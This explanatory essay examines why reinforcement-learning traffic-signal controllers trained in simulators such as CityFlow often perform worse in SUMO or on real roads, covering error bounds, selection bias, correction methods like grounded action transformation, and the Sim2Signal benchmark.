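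$$|V^\pi(s) - \hat V^\pi(s)| \;\le\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1-\varepsilon_R}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon_P/2)} \qquad (R_{max}=1)$$

If the model misplaces at most 0.5% of the probability at each step, at least $0.995^{200}$, or 37%, is still in the right place after 200 steps. The older bound is higher because its proof adds up the 0.5% errors, which total 100% over those steps.

Nobody can calculate $\varepsilon_P$ for SUMO or Grid2Op, because that would require the real transition probabilities. The measure is also very strict. If a car's next position is deterministic in both the simulator and reality, but the two positions differ by ten centimeters, the probability distributions don't overlap and $\varepsilon_P$ takes its maximum value of 2. The lemma therefore can't certify a simulator, but it helps identify which errors matter.

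Other results measure how far the predicted state is from the real one. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers systems in which each step multiplies an existing difference by at most $L$. If every step also adds an error of up to $\epsilon$, the total after $H$ steps can grow roughly like $\epsilon L^H/(L-1)$ when $L$ is above 1. With a ten-centimeter error per step and $L = 1.1$, the prediction can be off by 1.6 meters after ten steps and more than 100 meters after 50. With $L = 0.9$, earlier errors shrink at each step, so the total never exceeds one meter. The experiments in *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models* (2022) are consistent with this, since the prediction error soon leveled off in stable systems, although it varied widely between simulated robot tasks.

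Errors can also cancel out. Jamieson, who teaches a course on reinforcement learning theory at the University of Washington, presents the lemma as an exact equation. In terms of state values, it reads

$$V^\pi - \hat V^\pi = \gamma \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t (\hat P^\pi)^t (P^\pi - \hat P^\pi)V^\pi$$

where $P^\pi$ and $\hat P^\pi$ are the real and modeled transition probabilities under the policy. Each step's error counts only to the extent that it changes the value of where the system ends up. If a traffic simulator discharges one car too many as often as one too few, its average travel time may be nearly right. The lemma's bound assumes that every error points in the most harmful direction.

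### What feedback corrects

A controller that measures the system again before each decision can stop many model errors from building up. Suppose 15 cars arrive at a red light in each signal cycle. In the simulator, five cars leave per ten seconds of green, but on the street only four do. A fixed plan designed in the simulator would give them 30 seconds of green. On the street, only 12 cars would get through, so the queue would grow by three cars per cycle and reach 60 after 20 cycles. A controller that reads the detectors and holds the green until the queue is gone would use about 38 seconds, and the queue wouldn't grow as long as the cycle had that much time to spare. The simulated delay would still be too low, but by about the same amount in every cycle.

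Theorists have proved that for one class of problems, called linear-quadratic control, a controller designed on a slightly wrong model does almost as well as the best one. In these problems, the next state is a linear function of the current state and the action, plus noise, and the cost is quadratic. *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Mania, Tu and Recht, 2019) analyzes controllers designed as if the estimated system parameters were exact. These controllers' extra cost scales with the square of the parameter error, so an error ten times smaller makes the extra cost a hundred times smaller.

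The guarantee holds only for small errors in the model's parameters. The version in *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2025) requires the error to be below $\frac{1}{256}\lVert P\rVert^{-5}$, where $P$ is a matrix that describes how hard the system is to control. If $\lVert P\rVert$ is 2, the limit is about 0.0001. Real systems probably tolerate much larger errors. But the result is for linear systems, so it can't simply be applied to traffic lights, which switch between a few phases, or to power grids, where overloaded lines disconnect at a threshold.

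Feedback can also magnify an error that looked harmless. JuliaControl's *When are two systems similar?* works through an example from a textbook by Åström and Murray. Consider a system in which the output $y$ responds to the input $u$ as

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = -y + 100u$$

Without control, the output of the system $dy/dt = -y + 100u$ settles down. If the sign of the first term changes to $+y$, the output grows without bound, so the two systems look completely different. With the feedback $u = r - y$, where $r$ is the target, the equations become $dy/dt = -101y + 100r$ and $dy/dt = -99y + 100r$, which behave almost identically.

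A third system differs from the first only by two extra lags of 25 milliseconds each. With some measurement noise, the two would be very hard to tell apart in an uncontrolled test. Under the same feedback, the third system becomes unstable because the controller reacts strongly to information that is slightly out of date. Cutting the feedback to a fifth of its strength makes the system stable, but nothing in a simulator without the lags would train a policy to respond that weakly. Frank (2018), in *Control Theory Tutorial*, uses examples from the same book to argue that engineers should measure the difference between systems by how they behave in a feedback loop. Checking that a simulator reproduces traffic under a fixed signal plan does not test this, because the signals do not respond to the traffic.

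Feedback is thus a good reply to the lemma when the system can recover. A queue that grew too long at 8:15 may be gone by 8:30. But a crash or a blackout is much closer to the lemma's worst case, because no later decision can undo it. The reply is therefore stronger for claims about average delay than for claims about safety.

### Why the best-scoring policy tends to be overrated

The lemma concerns a policy fixed in advance. In practice, a learning program or an engineer chooses the policy because it did well in the simulator, which introduces selection bias.

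Suppose ten policies would all give an average travel time of 100 seconds on the street. The simulator misjudges each of them by five seconds, and each error is independently as likely to be too low as too high. The errors average out to about zero, so the simulator seems unbiased. But the engineer picks the policy with the lowest simulated time. That time will be 95 seconds unless the simulator overestimates all ten, which has a probability of 1 in 1,024. On the street, the chosen policy's average travel time will still be 100 seconds.

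The bias grows with the number of candidates. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of five seconds, the best of ten equally good policies looks about eight seconds better than it is, and the best of 1,000 looks about 16 seconds better. Reinforcement learning searches through a very large number of policies and keeps whatever raises the simulated reward, whether the gain comes from better control or from a mistake in the simulator. Running the winner for more hours in the same simulator does not reduce the bias, because it averages out random variation in car arrivals but repeats the simulator's mistakes.

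Choosing the policy that performs best in the simulator still helps when the policies really differ. If their real travel times and the simulator's errors follow bell curves with the same spread, about half of the chosen policy's apparent lead over the average policy is real.

Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, prove a general version of this for robots. They treat the unknown physical parameters, such as masses and friction, as random draws $\xi$ from an unknown distribution. Let $J(\theta,\xi)$ be the expected reward of policy $\theta$ in a world with parameters $\xi$, and $\hat J_n(\theta)$ its average over $n$ sampled simulators. The simulation optimization bias is

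$$b = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_\theta \hat J_n(\theta)\Big] - \max_\theta \mathbb{E}_\xi\big[J(\theta,\xi)\big] \;\ge\; 0$$

The first term is the highest score any policy gets in the sampled simulators, averaged over repeated samples. The second is the highest average score any policy can really achieve. The difference can't be negative because, in every sample, the winner scores at least as well as the truly best policy, whose own score averages out to its true value over repeated samples. Muratore and colleagues also show that the first term falls or stays the same as $n$ grows, so training on more simulators can reduce the bias but not increase it.

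They illustrate the bias with a person in a catapult who is on either Mars or Venus and wants to be shot as low as possible. With 30 sampled worlds, the best simulated shot was on average about 0.9 meters lower than any policy could really achieve across the two planets.

The theorem assumes that the real world comes from the same distribution as the simulators, so it covers wrong guesses about parameters but not effects that the simulators lack. For example, varying car lengths and braking rates would not correct for leaving out pedestrians.

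Some simulator faults would be easy for a learner to exploit. Suppose a modeler allows collisions in the traffic simulator SUMO, and the reward penalizes the controller for each waiting car. After a collision, SUMO by default moves the rear vehicle to its next road. Signal timings that caused collisions at the front of a queue would therefore clear waiting cars faster, and training would reinforce those timings.

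Policies optimized in a simulator can fail badly on real robots. Muratore and colleagues used two laboratory devices, a plate that tilts to bring a ball to its center and a cart that balances a pole. Policies trained in a single simulator with the manufacturer's parameter values solved both tasks in that simulator. On the real devices, they failed in all but two trials with the ball and in every trial with the pole. Policies trained with varied parameters worked in most cases. The experiments don't show which simulator errors the failed policies relied on, and these policies may just have been too finely tuned to one set of parameters.

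*Crossing the Reality Gap* (2013) provides more direct evidence that the search itself favors a simulator's errors. Optimizing a robot's behavior only in simulation produced solutions that did much worse in reality. A second method also estimated, from a small number of real trials, how closely the robot's simulated path would match its real one. It found solutions that scored almost the same in simulation and in reality. Other solutions scored higher in the simulator, so a search based only on simulated score would have passed over these. The result agrees with a hypothesis by Koos and colleagues, described in the review *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021), that the fittest solutions in simulation often rely on phenomena the simulator models poorly.

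Lobel and Parr also show that when a model is used to select a policy, the chosen policy can be worse than the best one by up to twice the lemma's error, because the model may underestimate the best policy and overestimate the chosen one, each by the full error. In the example with $\gamma = 0.99$, this is about 66 points out of 100. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) applies the same reasoning to picking from a list of candidates, and adds that the choice is certain to be right if the best candidate leads the next by more than twice the error. If a simulator's travel times can be off by five seconds, it is only certain to pick the better of two signal controllers when their real travel times differ by more than ten seconds. Many of the gaps between learned controllers and max-pressure were smaller than that.

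### Situations that the old controller never produced

Engineers calibrate a simulator on data from the existing controller, and those data may not cover the situations that a new controller creates. Suppose a side street connects two intersections, and no more than eight cars ever queue on it under the present signals. In one simulator, the street holds 15 cars before the queue blocks the intersection behind it, and in another it holds ten. Both fit the recorded traffic equally well, and no amount of data from the present signals could establish which is right. If a new controller let 12 cars gather before giving them a green light, the queue would block the intersection in the second simulator but not in the first.

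*PAC Reinforcement Learning with an Imperfect Model* (Jiang, 2018) refines the simulation lemma by weighting the model's error in each state and action by how often the policy goes there. If a policy meets a badly modeled situation in 2% of episodes, at most once in each, and the simulator is exact everywhere else, its simulated score is off by at most 2% of the maximum. If the policy meets that situation in every episode, the bound gives no useful guarantee. Calling a simulator accurate therefore makes little sense without specifying the controller.

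Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, derive a bound for a policy $\hat\pi$ that someone optimizes in a model fitted to recorded data. Let $J$ be the total discounted cost on the real system, $C$ the range of possible costs per step, and $\varepsilon$ the model's average transition error on the recorded data. If the optimization in the model is perfect, then for any other policy $\pi'$

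$$J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; J(\pi') + \frac{c^{\hat\pi} + c^{\pi'}}{2}\cdot\frac{\gamma\, C}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\varepsilon$$

The mismatch factor $c^{\pi}$ is the largest ratio, across all combinations of state and action, of how often policy $\pi$ visits a combination to how often it appears in the data. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $C = 1$ and a very small error of $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, the last term is about 1 on a scale of 100 if the data match both policies. If the new policy visits some congested state 50 times as often as the data do, the term rises to about 25. If it visits a state that the data never include, the ratio is infinite and the bound gives no assurance. Ross and Bagnell show that the bound is tight, meaning that the loss is this large in some systems.

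Optimizing a policy against a model makes the mismatch worse. Ross and Bagnell point out that a model may badly underestimate the penalty for being in states where it has few data, which encourages the learned policy to go there. In the side street example, a policy trained in the simulator that holds 15 cars would learn to store cars on that street, because the simulator applies no penalty for doing so. Ross and Bagnell describe the same problem for a helicopter. If engineers fit a model to an expert's flights, the data stay close to the intended path. The learned policy then drifts into regions where the model is poor, and flies badly.

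If the model is too pessimistic about a region, the policy avoids that region and the mistake goes unnoticed. Jiang gives an example of an agent that has to find the only gate in a barrier. The model is wrong about just one combination of state and action, showing the gate as closed. That makes it useless for finding the way through, and the agent has to test the barrier piece by piece in the real world. With this kind of error in a traffic simulator, a city would miss some improvement, but the new controller would not look better than it is.

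Ross and Bagnell's remedy is to run the current policy on the real system, add the results to the existing data, refit the model, find a new policy and repeat. The guarantee then no longer depends on how far the final policy departs from the original data. They note that control engineers already work in a similar way. For a city or grid operator, the drawback is that each round runs a policy on the live system before the model is reliable for that policy.

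An algorithm that Kearns and Singh designed for exploration suggests a more cautious option. It uses its model only in states it has visited many times, and treats all others as a dead end with no reward. The model then never overstates the value of leaving the familiar states, so a policy's score in the model is a lower bound on its real value, apart from the remaining error in the familiar states. A grid operator could do something similar by counting any departure from recorded conditions as a blackout. The resulting policy would rarely leave those conditions, but it would also miss any improvement beyond them.

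## Experiments in which a second simulator stands in for the real road

Researchers train a policy in one simulator and test it in a second one, which they treat as the real road. They can then measure how far the first simulator's transition probabilities are from those of the second, which nobody can do with a real road.

In the main traffic experiments, the policy trains in CityFlow and then runs in SUMO. The experimenter gives both programs the same streets, vehicles and signals, and changes one thing in SUMO, such as how quickly cars pull away from a light. If travel times rise sharply, that change is the likely cause. On a real street, the same rise could come from rain, a broken detector or roadworks, and finding out which might take months. The experimenter can also test conditions no city would allow, such as a rush hour with 70% of the detectors out of service.

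Researchers first run the policy in SUMO without any correction, which they call direct transfer. They then compare the results with those from methods that prepare the policy for the change.

### Whether CityFlow and SUMO produce the same traffic

CityFlow's developers found that its average travel times were within about 1% of SUMO's in light traffic. But averages can match even when individual trips differ. If two cars take 50 and 70 seconds in one simulator and 70 and 50 in the other, the averages are the same, although each car's time differs by 20 seconds. A learning program works from queues and speeds at each moment, so these differences could affect what it learns.

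In *Purpose in the Machine*, Chen and colleagues compared the two programs on finer measures. They sent the same vehicles along the same routes under the same fixed signal plan, and varied four things:

- **Car-following model (five).** Two were versions of the Krauß rule, CityFlow's own and SUMO's. The others were models by Wagner and by Wiedemann and a model of adaptive cruise control.
- **Driver type (six).** Drivers were aggressive or courteous, and young, middle-aged or old. Aggressive young drivers kept a minimum gap of 1.2 meters and one second, and courteous old drivers 2.5 meters and 1.9 seconds.
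- **Gap tolerance (five levels).** This sets how small a gap a driver accepts when changing lanes.
- **Road network (four).** Two were synthetic four-by-four grids, one of them congested. The other two were a single intersection in Ingolstadt and a stretch of seven intersections that includes it.

They ran each combination nine times and calculated eight measures of disagreement. Six are root mean squared errors, for travel time, waiting time, vehicles per lane, queued vehicles per lane, speed and acceleration. Squaring the differences before averaging stops them from canceling out. The last two compare how all vehicles, and queued vehicles, are distributed over the network. They use the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

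$$D_{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_i P_i \ln\frac{P_i}{Q_i}$$

which is zero only if the distributions $P$ and $Q$ are identical. For example, if one simulator puts half the vehicles on each of two roads and the other puts three quarters of them on one road, the divergence is about 0.14.

All eight measures were significantly above zero for every combination, so Chen and colleagues rejected the idea that the two simulators produce equivalent traffic.

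The test was almost certain to reject, because none of the measures can be negative and their averages are therefore above zero unless the programs agree exactly. SUMO's simulated drivers slow down at random, so SUMO would probably fail the same test against another SUMO run with different random numbers. The rejection therefore doesn't show that the differences are large enough to matter for a controller.

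The sizes of the differences are more informative. In Chen and colleagues' statistical model, the baseline errors in travel time and waiting time were less than half as large on the uncongested grid as on the congested one. The two grids also have different numbers of lanes, so congestion may not explain all of the difference. Errors in speed and acceleration were larger on the uncongested grid, perhaps because cars in a queue have a speed near zero in any simulator.

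Switching CityFlow from its own version of the Krauß rule to SUMO's generally made no significant difference, so copying the car-following formula from one program to the other is not enough to make them agree. The remaining disagreement could come from other aspects of driver behavior, the handling of traffic signals, randomness or the order of each program's calculations.

### How much a policy can lose

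That comparison used signals on a fixed plan, so it doesn't show how a learned controller would fare. In *Uncertainty-aware Grounded Action Transformation towards Sim-to-Real Transfer for Traffic Signal Control* (2023), Da, Mei and colleagues trained a Q-learning controller in CityFlow, where the average trip took 111 seconds. They then ran it in SUMO with weaker acceleration and braking and a short startup delay. The average trip took 206 seconds with their rain settings and 332 seconds with their snow settings.

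No controller could have prevented all of this increase. Cars in the snow settings accelerate at 0.5 m/s² instead of 2.6, so they need 27 seconds to reach a city speed of about 13 m/s, compared with five seconds on a dry road. That is probably slow even for a snowy street. The gap between the two simulators therefore includes unavoidable delay from the weather as well as delay from using a policy suited to dry roads. Training a policy from scratch in the snow settings would help separate these two sources of delay, but Da and colleagues report no such run.

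### Training on many versions of the traffic

Domain randomization, which varies the simulator's parameters during training, is the simplest way to prepare a policy for unfamiliar traffic. It needs no data from the target road.

In the version that Al Rafi and colleagues tested, the program draws random values for following time, minimum gap, acceleration, braking and vehicle length before each episode. Acceleration, for instance, follows a bell curve with a mean of 2.63 m/s² and a standard deviation of 1.36, cut off at 0.1 and 7.0.

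A controller trained on wide ranges of settings may still get little practice with rare combinations. The snow settings in that benchmark combine an acceleration of 0.5 m/s² with braking of 1.5 m/s². Both values are inside the training ranges, but the program draws them independently, and values this low are uncommon. By these figures, traffic that accelerates and brakes at least this slowly would come up in only one or two of the 300 training episodes.

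Randomization can also make a policy worse in ordinary conditions. Al Rafi and colleagues ran one test at a quiet intersection in Ingolstadt where the detectors covered only the last 100 meters of road. The uncorrected policy averaged 36 seconds, while a policy trained with random sensor faults averaged 154 seconds.

Parameter-space adaptation uses data from the target road to narrow the ranges of the driver parameters. The program runs the policy on that road for an episode, estimates which parameters would best explain the traffic, and draws the parameters for the next training episode from that estimate. As data accumulate, the simulated drivers should resemble those on the target road more closely. The method can correct only differences that the chosen parameters can express.

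Meta-learning trains a policy to adapt quickly. The program draws one version of the traffic, trains a copy of the policy on it for a few updates and scores the result. It then adjusts the original policy so that its copies will do better after those few updates, and repeats this with many other versions of the traffic. On a new road, the policy should then need only a short period of further learning. Müller and Sabatelli (2023) applied this idea to traffic signals, alongside domain randomization, in *Bridging the Reality Gap of Reinforcement Learning based Traffic Signal Control*. The drawback is that the policy still has to learn on the street, and a main reason for using simulators was to avoid that. The benchmark by Al Rafi and colleagues doesn't include meta-learning, so it doesn't show how the method compares with the others.

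### Changing actions inside the simulator

Grounded action transformation leaves the simulator's parameters alone and changes the actions it carries out. It uses two neural networks:

1. A forward model $f$, trained on data from the target road, predicts the next state there from the current state $s$ and the policy's action $a$.
2. An inverse model $h$, trained on data from the simulator, finds the action that would produce that predicted state in the simulator.

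During training, the simulator carries out the replacement, or grounded, action

$$\hat a = h\big(s,\, f(s,a)\big)$$

Suppose 12 cars are waiting on the north-south road and the policy selects ten seconds of green for that road. In the simulator, five cars would leave, but the forward model, trained on a snowy road, predicts that only one will. The inverse model is then used to find an action that would leave 11 cars waiting in the simulator. It might replace the green with a different phase, which leaves all 12 waiting. The policy's short green therefore appears to have almost no effect, and over many such steps the policy learns to hold greens longer in snow. On the target road, the controller carries out the policy's actions unchanged.

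The example also suggests that the method could fall short because a signal controller has only a few phases to choose from, and perhaps none of them would produce the predicted state.

Neural networks are also unreliable in situations that were rare in their training data, and a policy that is still exploring runs into many of them. UGAT, the method Da and colleagues propose, therefore estimates how uncertain each replacement action is. If the uncertainty reaches a threshold, the simulator carries out the original action instead. UGAT regularly resets the threshold to the average uncertainty in recent training.

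UGAT reduced the average trip from 206 to 183 seconds in the rain settings and from 332 to 284 seconds in the snow settings, removing a little under a quarter of each gap. In a milder test with lightly loaded trucks, direct transfer left a gap of 48 seconds, the plain method 45 and UGAT 33. The plain method's three-second improvement is smaller than the variation between training runs. UGAT's result also depends on the threshold. With a fixed threshold of 0.2, it left a gap of 69 seconds, which is worse than no correction.

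Real intersections affect one another, because a green light at one sends cars to the next. Turnau, Da and colleagues (2025), in *Joint-Local Grounded Action Transformation for Sim-to-Real Transfer in Multi-Agent Traffic Control*, adapted the method to several signals. A single pair of models for the whole network would capture these effects but becomes hard to train as the network grows, so their version, JL-GAT, gives each signal its own pair. Each pair takes the states and actions of nearby signals as extra inputs, because it would otherwise ignore the neighbors.

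The replacement action for signal A is based on the assumption that its neighbor B will take the action selected by B's policy. If the program also replaces B's action, that assumption is false, and A's replacement may no longer make the simulator more realistic. Turnau and colleagues tried two remedies. One was to correct only signals that aren't next to each other in each round of training. With three signals in a row, for example, the program corrects the two outer ones and then the middle one. The other was to correct each signal at random with a probability of one divided by the number of signals.

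They tested JL-GAT on a row of three intersections, again training in CityFlow and testing in SUMO with rain settings. These are the average travel times:

| | Seconds |
|---|---|
| In CityFlow, where the policy trained | 121 |
| In SUMO with rain, direct transfer | 310 |
| In SUMO with rain, separate models for each signal | 277 |
| In SUMO with rain, JL-GAT with random correction | 263 |

JL-GAT removed about a quarter of the gap here. In snow it removed only 5%, cutting the average trip from 473 to 456 seconds.

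Even these gains may be overstated. For each adapted policy, Turnau and colleagues report the training epoch with the lowest travel time in SUMO, but they chose the direct-transfer policy by its score in CityFlow. The adapted policies could therefore look better partly because the reported result is the best of many SUMO runs. To choose a policy this way, a city would have to try many versions on its own streets.

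Action transformation also needs data from the target road. UGAT can use existing logs, though these may contain few of the situations that a new policy creates. The benchmark by Al Rafi and colleagues instead runs the current policy on the target road for 100 one-hour episodes. On a street with one suitable peak hour per day, this would take more than three months.

### Allowing for delayed signals

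Some signals show drivers a countdown before the light changes, so a controller's decision takes effect only after the countdown ends. A policy trained without this delay reacts to queues that its earlier decisions are about to clear.

Suppose a simple traffic-light policy makes a decision every ten seconds, each decision takes effect 20 seconds later, and five cars can leave during ten seconds of green. Twelve cars are waiting at a red light on the north-south road, and the policy requests a north-south green whenever it sees cars there. The first green starts at 20 seconds, and the road is empty at 50. But the policy still saw cars at 30 and 40 seconds and requested more green each time, so the light stays green for an empty road until 70 seconds while drivers on the other road wait.

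A controller can avoid this by predicting what the traffic will be when its decision takes effect. After 30 seconds, seven cars remain and two ten-second greens are still to come. The controller calculates that these greens will clear the road by the 50-second mark, so it requests a green for the other road from then on. In the benchmark by Al Rafi and colleagues, a method called Delayed-Q makes this prediction one pending decision at a time. Another, PRLight, predicts the traffic at the end of the countdown in a single step and accounts for neighboring intersections.

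Predicting the delay's effect makes a large difference. On a network of 16 intersections in Tempe, Arizona, the average trip took 76 seconds in CityFlow without a delay. In SUMO with a 20-second delay, it took 554 seconds under direct transfer and 95 seconds with PRLight. A policy trained with the delay but acting on current readings still averaged 390 seconds, so training with the delay helped much less than predicting its effect. Max-pressure control, a simple rule that reacts to queues, averaged 582 seconds, so the delay harmed it about as much as it harmed direct transfer.

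### Thirty-three mismatches on ten road networks

Each of these methods did well in the setting its developers built for it. In Sim2Signal, published in September 2026, Al Rafi and colleagues compared 18 methods under the same rules. They used single intersections and larger networks in Tempe, Bullhead City, Cologne, Ingolstadt and Hangzhou, with up to 16 signals each. They trained two kinds of controller, a deep Q-network (DQN) and PressLight, and ran them in SUMO with one of 33 mismatches:

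| Gap | What differs in SUMO | Settings |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Noisy readings, failed detectors, short detection zones, or all three | 16 |
| Action: delay | Decisions take effect 20 to 60 seconds late | 4 |
| Action: phase changes | Minimum green times apply, and most settings forbid some phase changes | 5 |
| Transition | Lightly or heavily loaded vehicles, rain, snow | 4 |
| Reward | The city's real goal gives other weights to efficiency, emissions, safety or fairness | 4 |

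Before adding any mismatch, the researchers calibrated CityFlow and SUMO against each other, which left differences in average travel time of 0.3 to 19 seconds. Many of the mismatches raised travel times by hundreds of seconds, so most of that increase can't come from the ordinary differences between the two simulators.

Every kind of gap reduced performance, and the delays caused the largest median loss. The delays were also among the easiest problems to correct. In the DQN results, both prediction methods improved on direct transfer on every network and at every delay, even though they assumed a delay of 20 seconds and the actual delay was up to 60. The improvement could be small. At a single intersection in Hangzhou with a 20-second delay, PRLight cut the average trip from 356 to 326 seconds.

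Forbidden phase changes hurt performance less, and every method that Al Rafi and colleagues tried against them helped on average. The best results came from adding a shield, which replaces any forbidden phase with the highest-ranked phase that the rules allow. Without the shield, a forbidden request leaves the signal in its current phase.

No method worked everywhere on the other gaps. The three cases below show how much the results varied. Each lists average travel times in seconds for the DQN controller, with max-pressure and a fixed plan for comparison.

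| | 16 intersections in Tempe, 20-second delay | One intersection in Tempe, snow | One intersection in Cologne, half the detectors failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| In CityFlow, no mismatch | 76 | 143 | 42 |
| Direct transfer | 554 | 1,179 | 102 |
| Best correction method | 95 | 214 | 213 |
| Max-pressure | 582 | 307 | 116 |
| Fixed plan | not tested | 221 | 114 |

The snow case shows that even a simulator's ranking of two controllers can be unreliable. In CityFlow, the learned controller averaged 143 seconds and the fixed plan 192, so a city would have chosen the learned controller. In the snow settings, the fixed plan's average rose only to 221 seconds. The intersection jammed under the learned controller, and only 423 vehicles finished their trips within the hour, compared with 1,661 after the best correction. The fixed plan's small increase suggests that most of the learned controller's loss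 was avoidable, but the correction only brought the learned controller back to about the level of the fixed plan.

In Cologne, every correction method made the average trip longer. Each detector in this test had a 50% chance of failing, and a failed detector always reported an empty lane. The methods had trained on failure rates of 10% to 30%, which may partly explain the result. It can't fully explain it, because all six methods shortened the average trip under PressLight at the same intersection and failure rate. The best method reduced it from 86 to 55 seconds.

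Al Rafi and colleagues conclude that the most successful methods tend to estimate what has changed, as delay prediction does. For sensor faults, the method with the lowest median gap was a network that reconstructs the true readings from the faulty ones. Methods that train the policy on features the faults hardly affect did worse. This pattern has many exceptions. In the mildest of four settings with three sensor faults at once on Bullhead City's three intersections, PressLight averaged 164 seconds with domain randomization and 252 with reconstruction. For changes in driving behavior, estimating the new parameters and training on random ones worked about equally well.

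CityFlow can't calculate emissions, so Al Rafi and colleagues had to measure the reward gap differently. They trained a reference policy in SUMO on the city's real goal and measured how far the other policies fell short of its performance. Two of their three correction methods did worse than no correction. The third, which estimates the hidden weights of the real goal, did better. Its design protected against a worse result by keeping the original policy as a candidate and selecting whichever policy scored best in SUMO.

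Their first fairness goal also shows how easily a score can reward the wrong thing. It penalized differences in how many vehicles the controller let through from each direction. A gridlocked intersection scored very well because hardly anyone got through from any direction. They fixed this by adding a penalty for waiting time.

Congested networks generally lost the most, which fits Chen and colleagues' finding that the simulators' travel times disagree more in congestion. Corrections also recovered the most in those networks. At the quietest intersection, in Ingolstadt, there was little to recover, and some settings ended up worse after correction.

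### How much weight the comparisons can bear

The ranking of the gaps depends on how severe the experimenters made each one. Delay did the most harm, but the delays tested were 20 to 60 seconds, and a two-second delay would presumably have done much less. Some of the sensor settings have better support. Al Rafi and colleagues cite a seven-month study of 2,263 freeway detectors in which 25% reported no data, so the 5% and 20% failure rates they tested are plausible. They describe their higher rates as stress tests. A city would need to know how large each gap is on its own streets before it could use the ranking to set priorities.

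Each result also comes from a single training run, and some look erratic. On Bullhead City's three intersections, travel time under the uncorrected DQN controller averaged 1,349 seconds when detectors covered 100 meters of road, 2,076 with 50 meters, 386 with 20 meters and 1,646 with 10 meters. There is no obvious reason for the controller to do so much better with 20 meters than with 50. Under max-pressure, travel time rose steadily as coverage shrank, from 143 to 579 seconds. Another training run of the DQN controller might have produced quite different numbers. The broad patterns across 3,760 runs are therefore more reliable than any single result in the tables.

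The two controllers can also react very differently to the same fault. Al Rafi and colleagues found that, before correction, DQN averaged 2,333 seconds and PressLight 131 at Bullhead City's single intersection with detectors that covered 100 meters. An engineer who had tested only PressLight would have concluded that the shorter detection zone was harmless. After the best correction, the two controllers' results were within a factor of two of each other in 76% of cases.

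The scoring favors the correction methods, as in the JL-GAT experiments. For most gaps, Al Rafi and colleagues report the average of the five best versions of each corrected policy in SUMO, but only one run of the uncorrected policy. They call this rule deliberately generous and argue that a gap that remains under it would also remain under a stricter one. That argument holds for the failures, but the successes are probably overstated.

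Apart from the combined sensor faults, the benchmark introduces one kind of gap at a time. That makes causes easier to identify, but real conditions often change together. Snow slows cars and can also cover a camera's lens. A controller that copes with either problem alone might fail when both occur, and adding the two separate losses would not predict that failure. Al Rafi and colleagues leave combinations of different gaps to future work.

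A more basic limit is that the target is still a simulator. CityFlow and SUMO both use versions of the Krauß rule, and the experimenters gave them the same roads and demand. Neither training nor testing included pedestrians, so a policy that ignored them could still appear to transfer perfectly. Crashes are also missing, because SUMO's drivers brake in time. In its safety setting, the benchmark counts near misses between a car and the one ahead, but not conflicts between crossing streams of traffic.

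A bad result is therefore more informative than a good one, as with scores in a single simulator. A policy that passes has coped only with the differences that someone thought to include between the two simulators, and running more tests will not reveal a mistake that both simulators share.

Chen and colleagues call this a chicken-and-egg problem, because simulators are supposed to replace the collection of real data, but validating them requires real data. They suggest that connected vehicles, which report their own movements, may soon supply data detailed enough for validation.

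## Checking simulators against recorded traffic and power failures

Recorded events can expose mistakes that two simulators share. Traffic engineers routinely compare their models with vehicle counts. Grid engineers can replay a blackout because sensors record voltage and power flow while the grid is failing.

### Calibrating a traffic model

A traffic model needs inputs for driver behavior and for demand, meaning how many vehicles enter, where and when, and where they go. The analyst enters the real road layout and signal timings, runs the model several times with different random numbers, and compares the average results with detector counts. If too few vehicles get through somewhere, the analyst adjusts the inputs and runs the model again.

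The usual measure of fit is the GEH statistic, named after the initials of its inventor, the transport planner Geoffrey E. Havers. For a modeled flow $M$ and a counted flow $C$, both in vehicles per hour,

$$GEH = \sqrt{\frac{2(M-C)^2}{M+C}}$$

If the model gives 1,100 vehicles an hour and the detector counted 1,000, the GEH statistic is $\sqrt{20{,}000/2{,}100}$, or about 3.1. This is under the usual threshold of 5, but the model would still fail on a state road in Texas, because TxDOT requires values below 3 on all state road segments and ramps. On local roads, TxDOT requires values below 5 on at least 85% of segments.

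The GEH formula is a compromise between absolute and percentage error. An error of 10% gives a GEH of 1.0 on a street with 100 vehicles an hour and 6.2 on a freeway with 4,000. This is sensible for judging a whole network, but it allows large percentage errors on small streets. A model that sends 155 vehicles an hour down a side street where detectors counted 100 has a GEH of 4.9 and passes the usual test. A signal controller trained in that model would learn to give the side street too much green time.

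FHWA, the US highway agency, moved away from fixed thresholds in its 2019 guidelines, *TAT Volume III*. The guidelines aim to replace all subjective criteria with statistical ones derived from observed data, and to test whether a model reproduces how bottlenecks form and clear. The analyst groups similar days, picks a representative one and measures how much the others vary around it. Suppose a trip along a corridor at 8:00 takes ten minutes on the representative day, with a standard deviation of 1.5 minutes across the group. About 95% of simulated values should then fall within two standard deviations of the recorded ones (roughly 7 to 13 minutes at 8:00), and two thirds should fall within one. TxDOT's *13.5.2.4 FHWA Traffic Analysis Toolbox, Volume III (2019) Requirements* explains that two more criteria limit the average error and any consistent bias, so a model can't pass if its trips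 are slightly too fast all morning.

### Two models that fit the same counts

Traffic counts are a poor test of how well a simulator models drivers. If a road has spare capacity, every vehicle that enters also leaves, so the modeled flow will match the counted flow whenever the demand is right. The GEH would be close to zero even if the simulated drivers were much too quick or too slow.

Congested roads provide a better test, but different errors can cancel out. The number of cars that pass in a green light of $G$ seconds is roughly

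$$n = \frac{G - L}{h}$$

where $L$ is the time lost while drivers start moving and $h$ is the time between cars after that. Suppose a lane gets 30 seconds of green in every 90-second cycle, and detectors count 480 cars an hour, or 12 per green. In model A, drivers lose no time at the start and pass every 2.5 seconds. In model B, they lose six seconds and then pass every two seconds. Both models give exactly 12 cars per green.

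A new controller then switches twice as often, giving the lane 15 seconds of green in every 45-second cycle, which is the same share of green time as before. Both models fit the old plan, but one of them gives badly wrong results for the new one. In Model A, 480 cars an hour still get through, at six per green. In Model B, an average of 4.5 get through per green, or 360 an hour, so the queue grows by 120 cars every hour.

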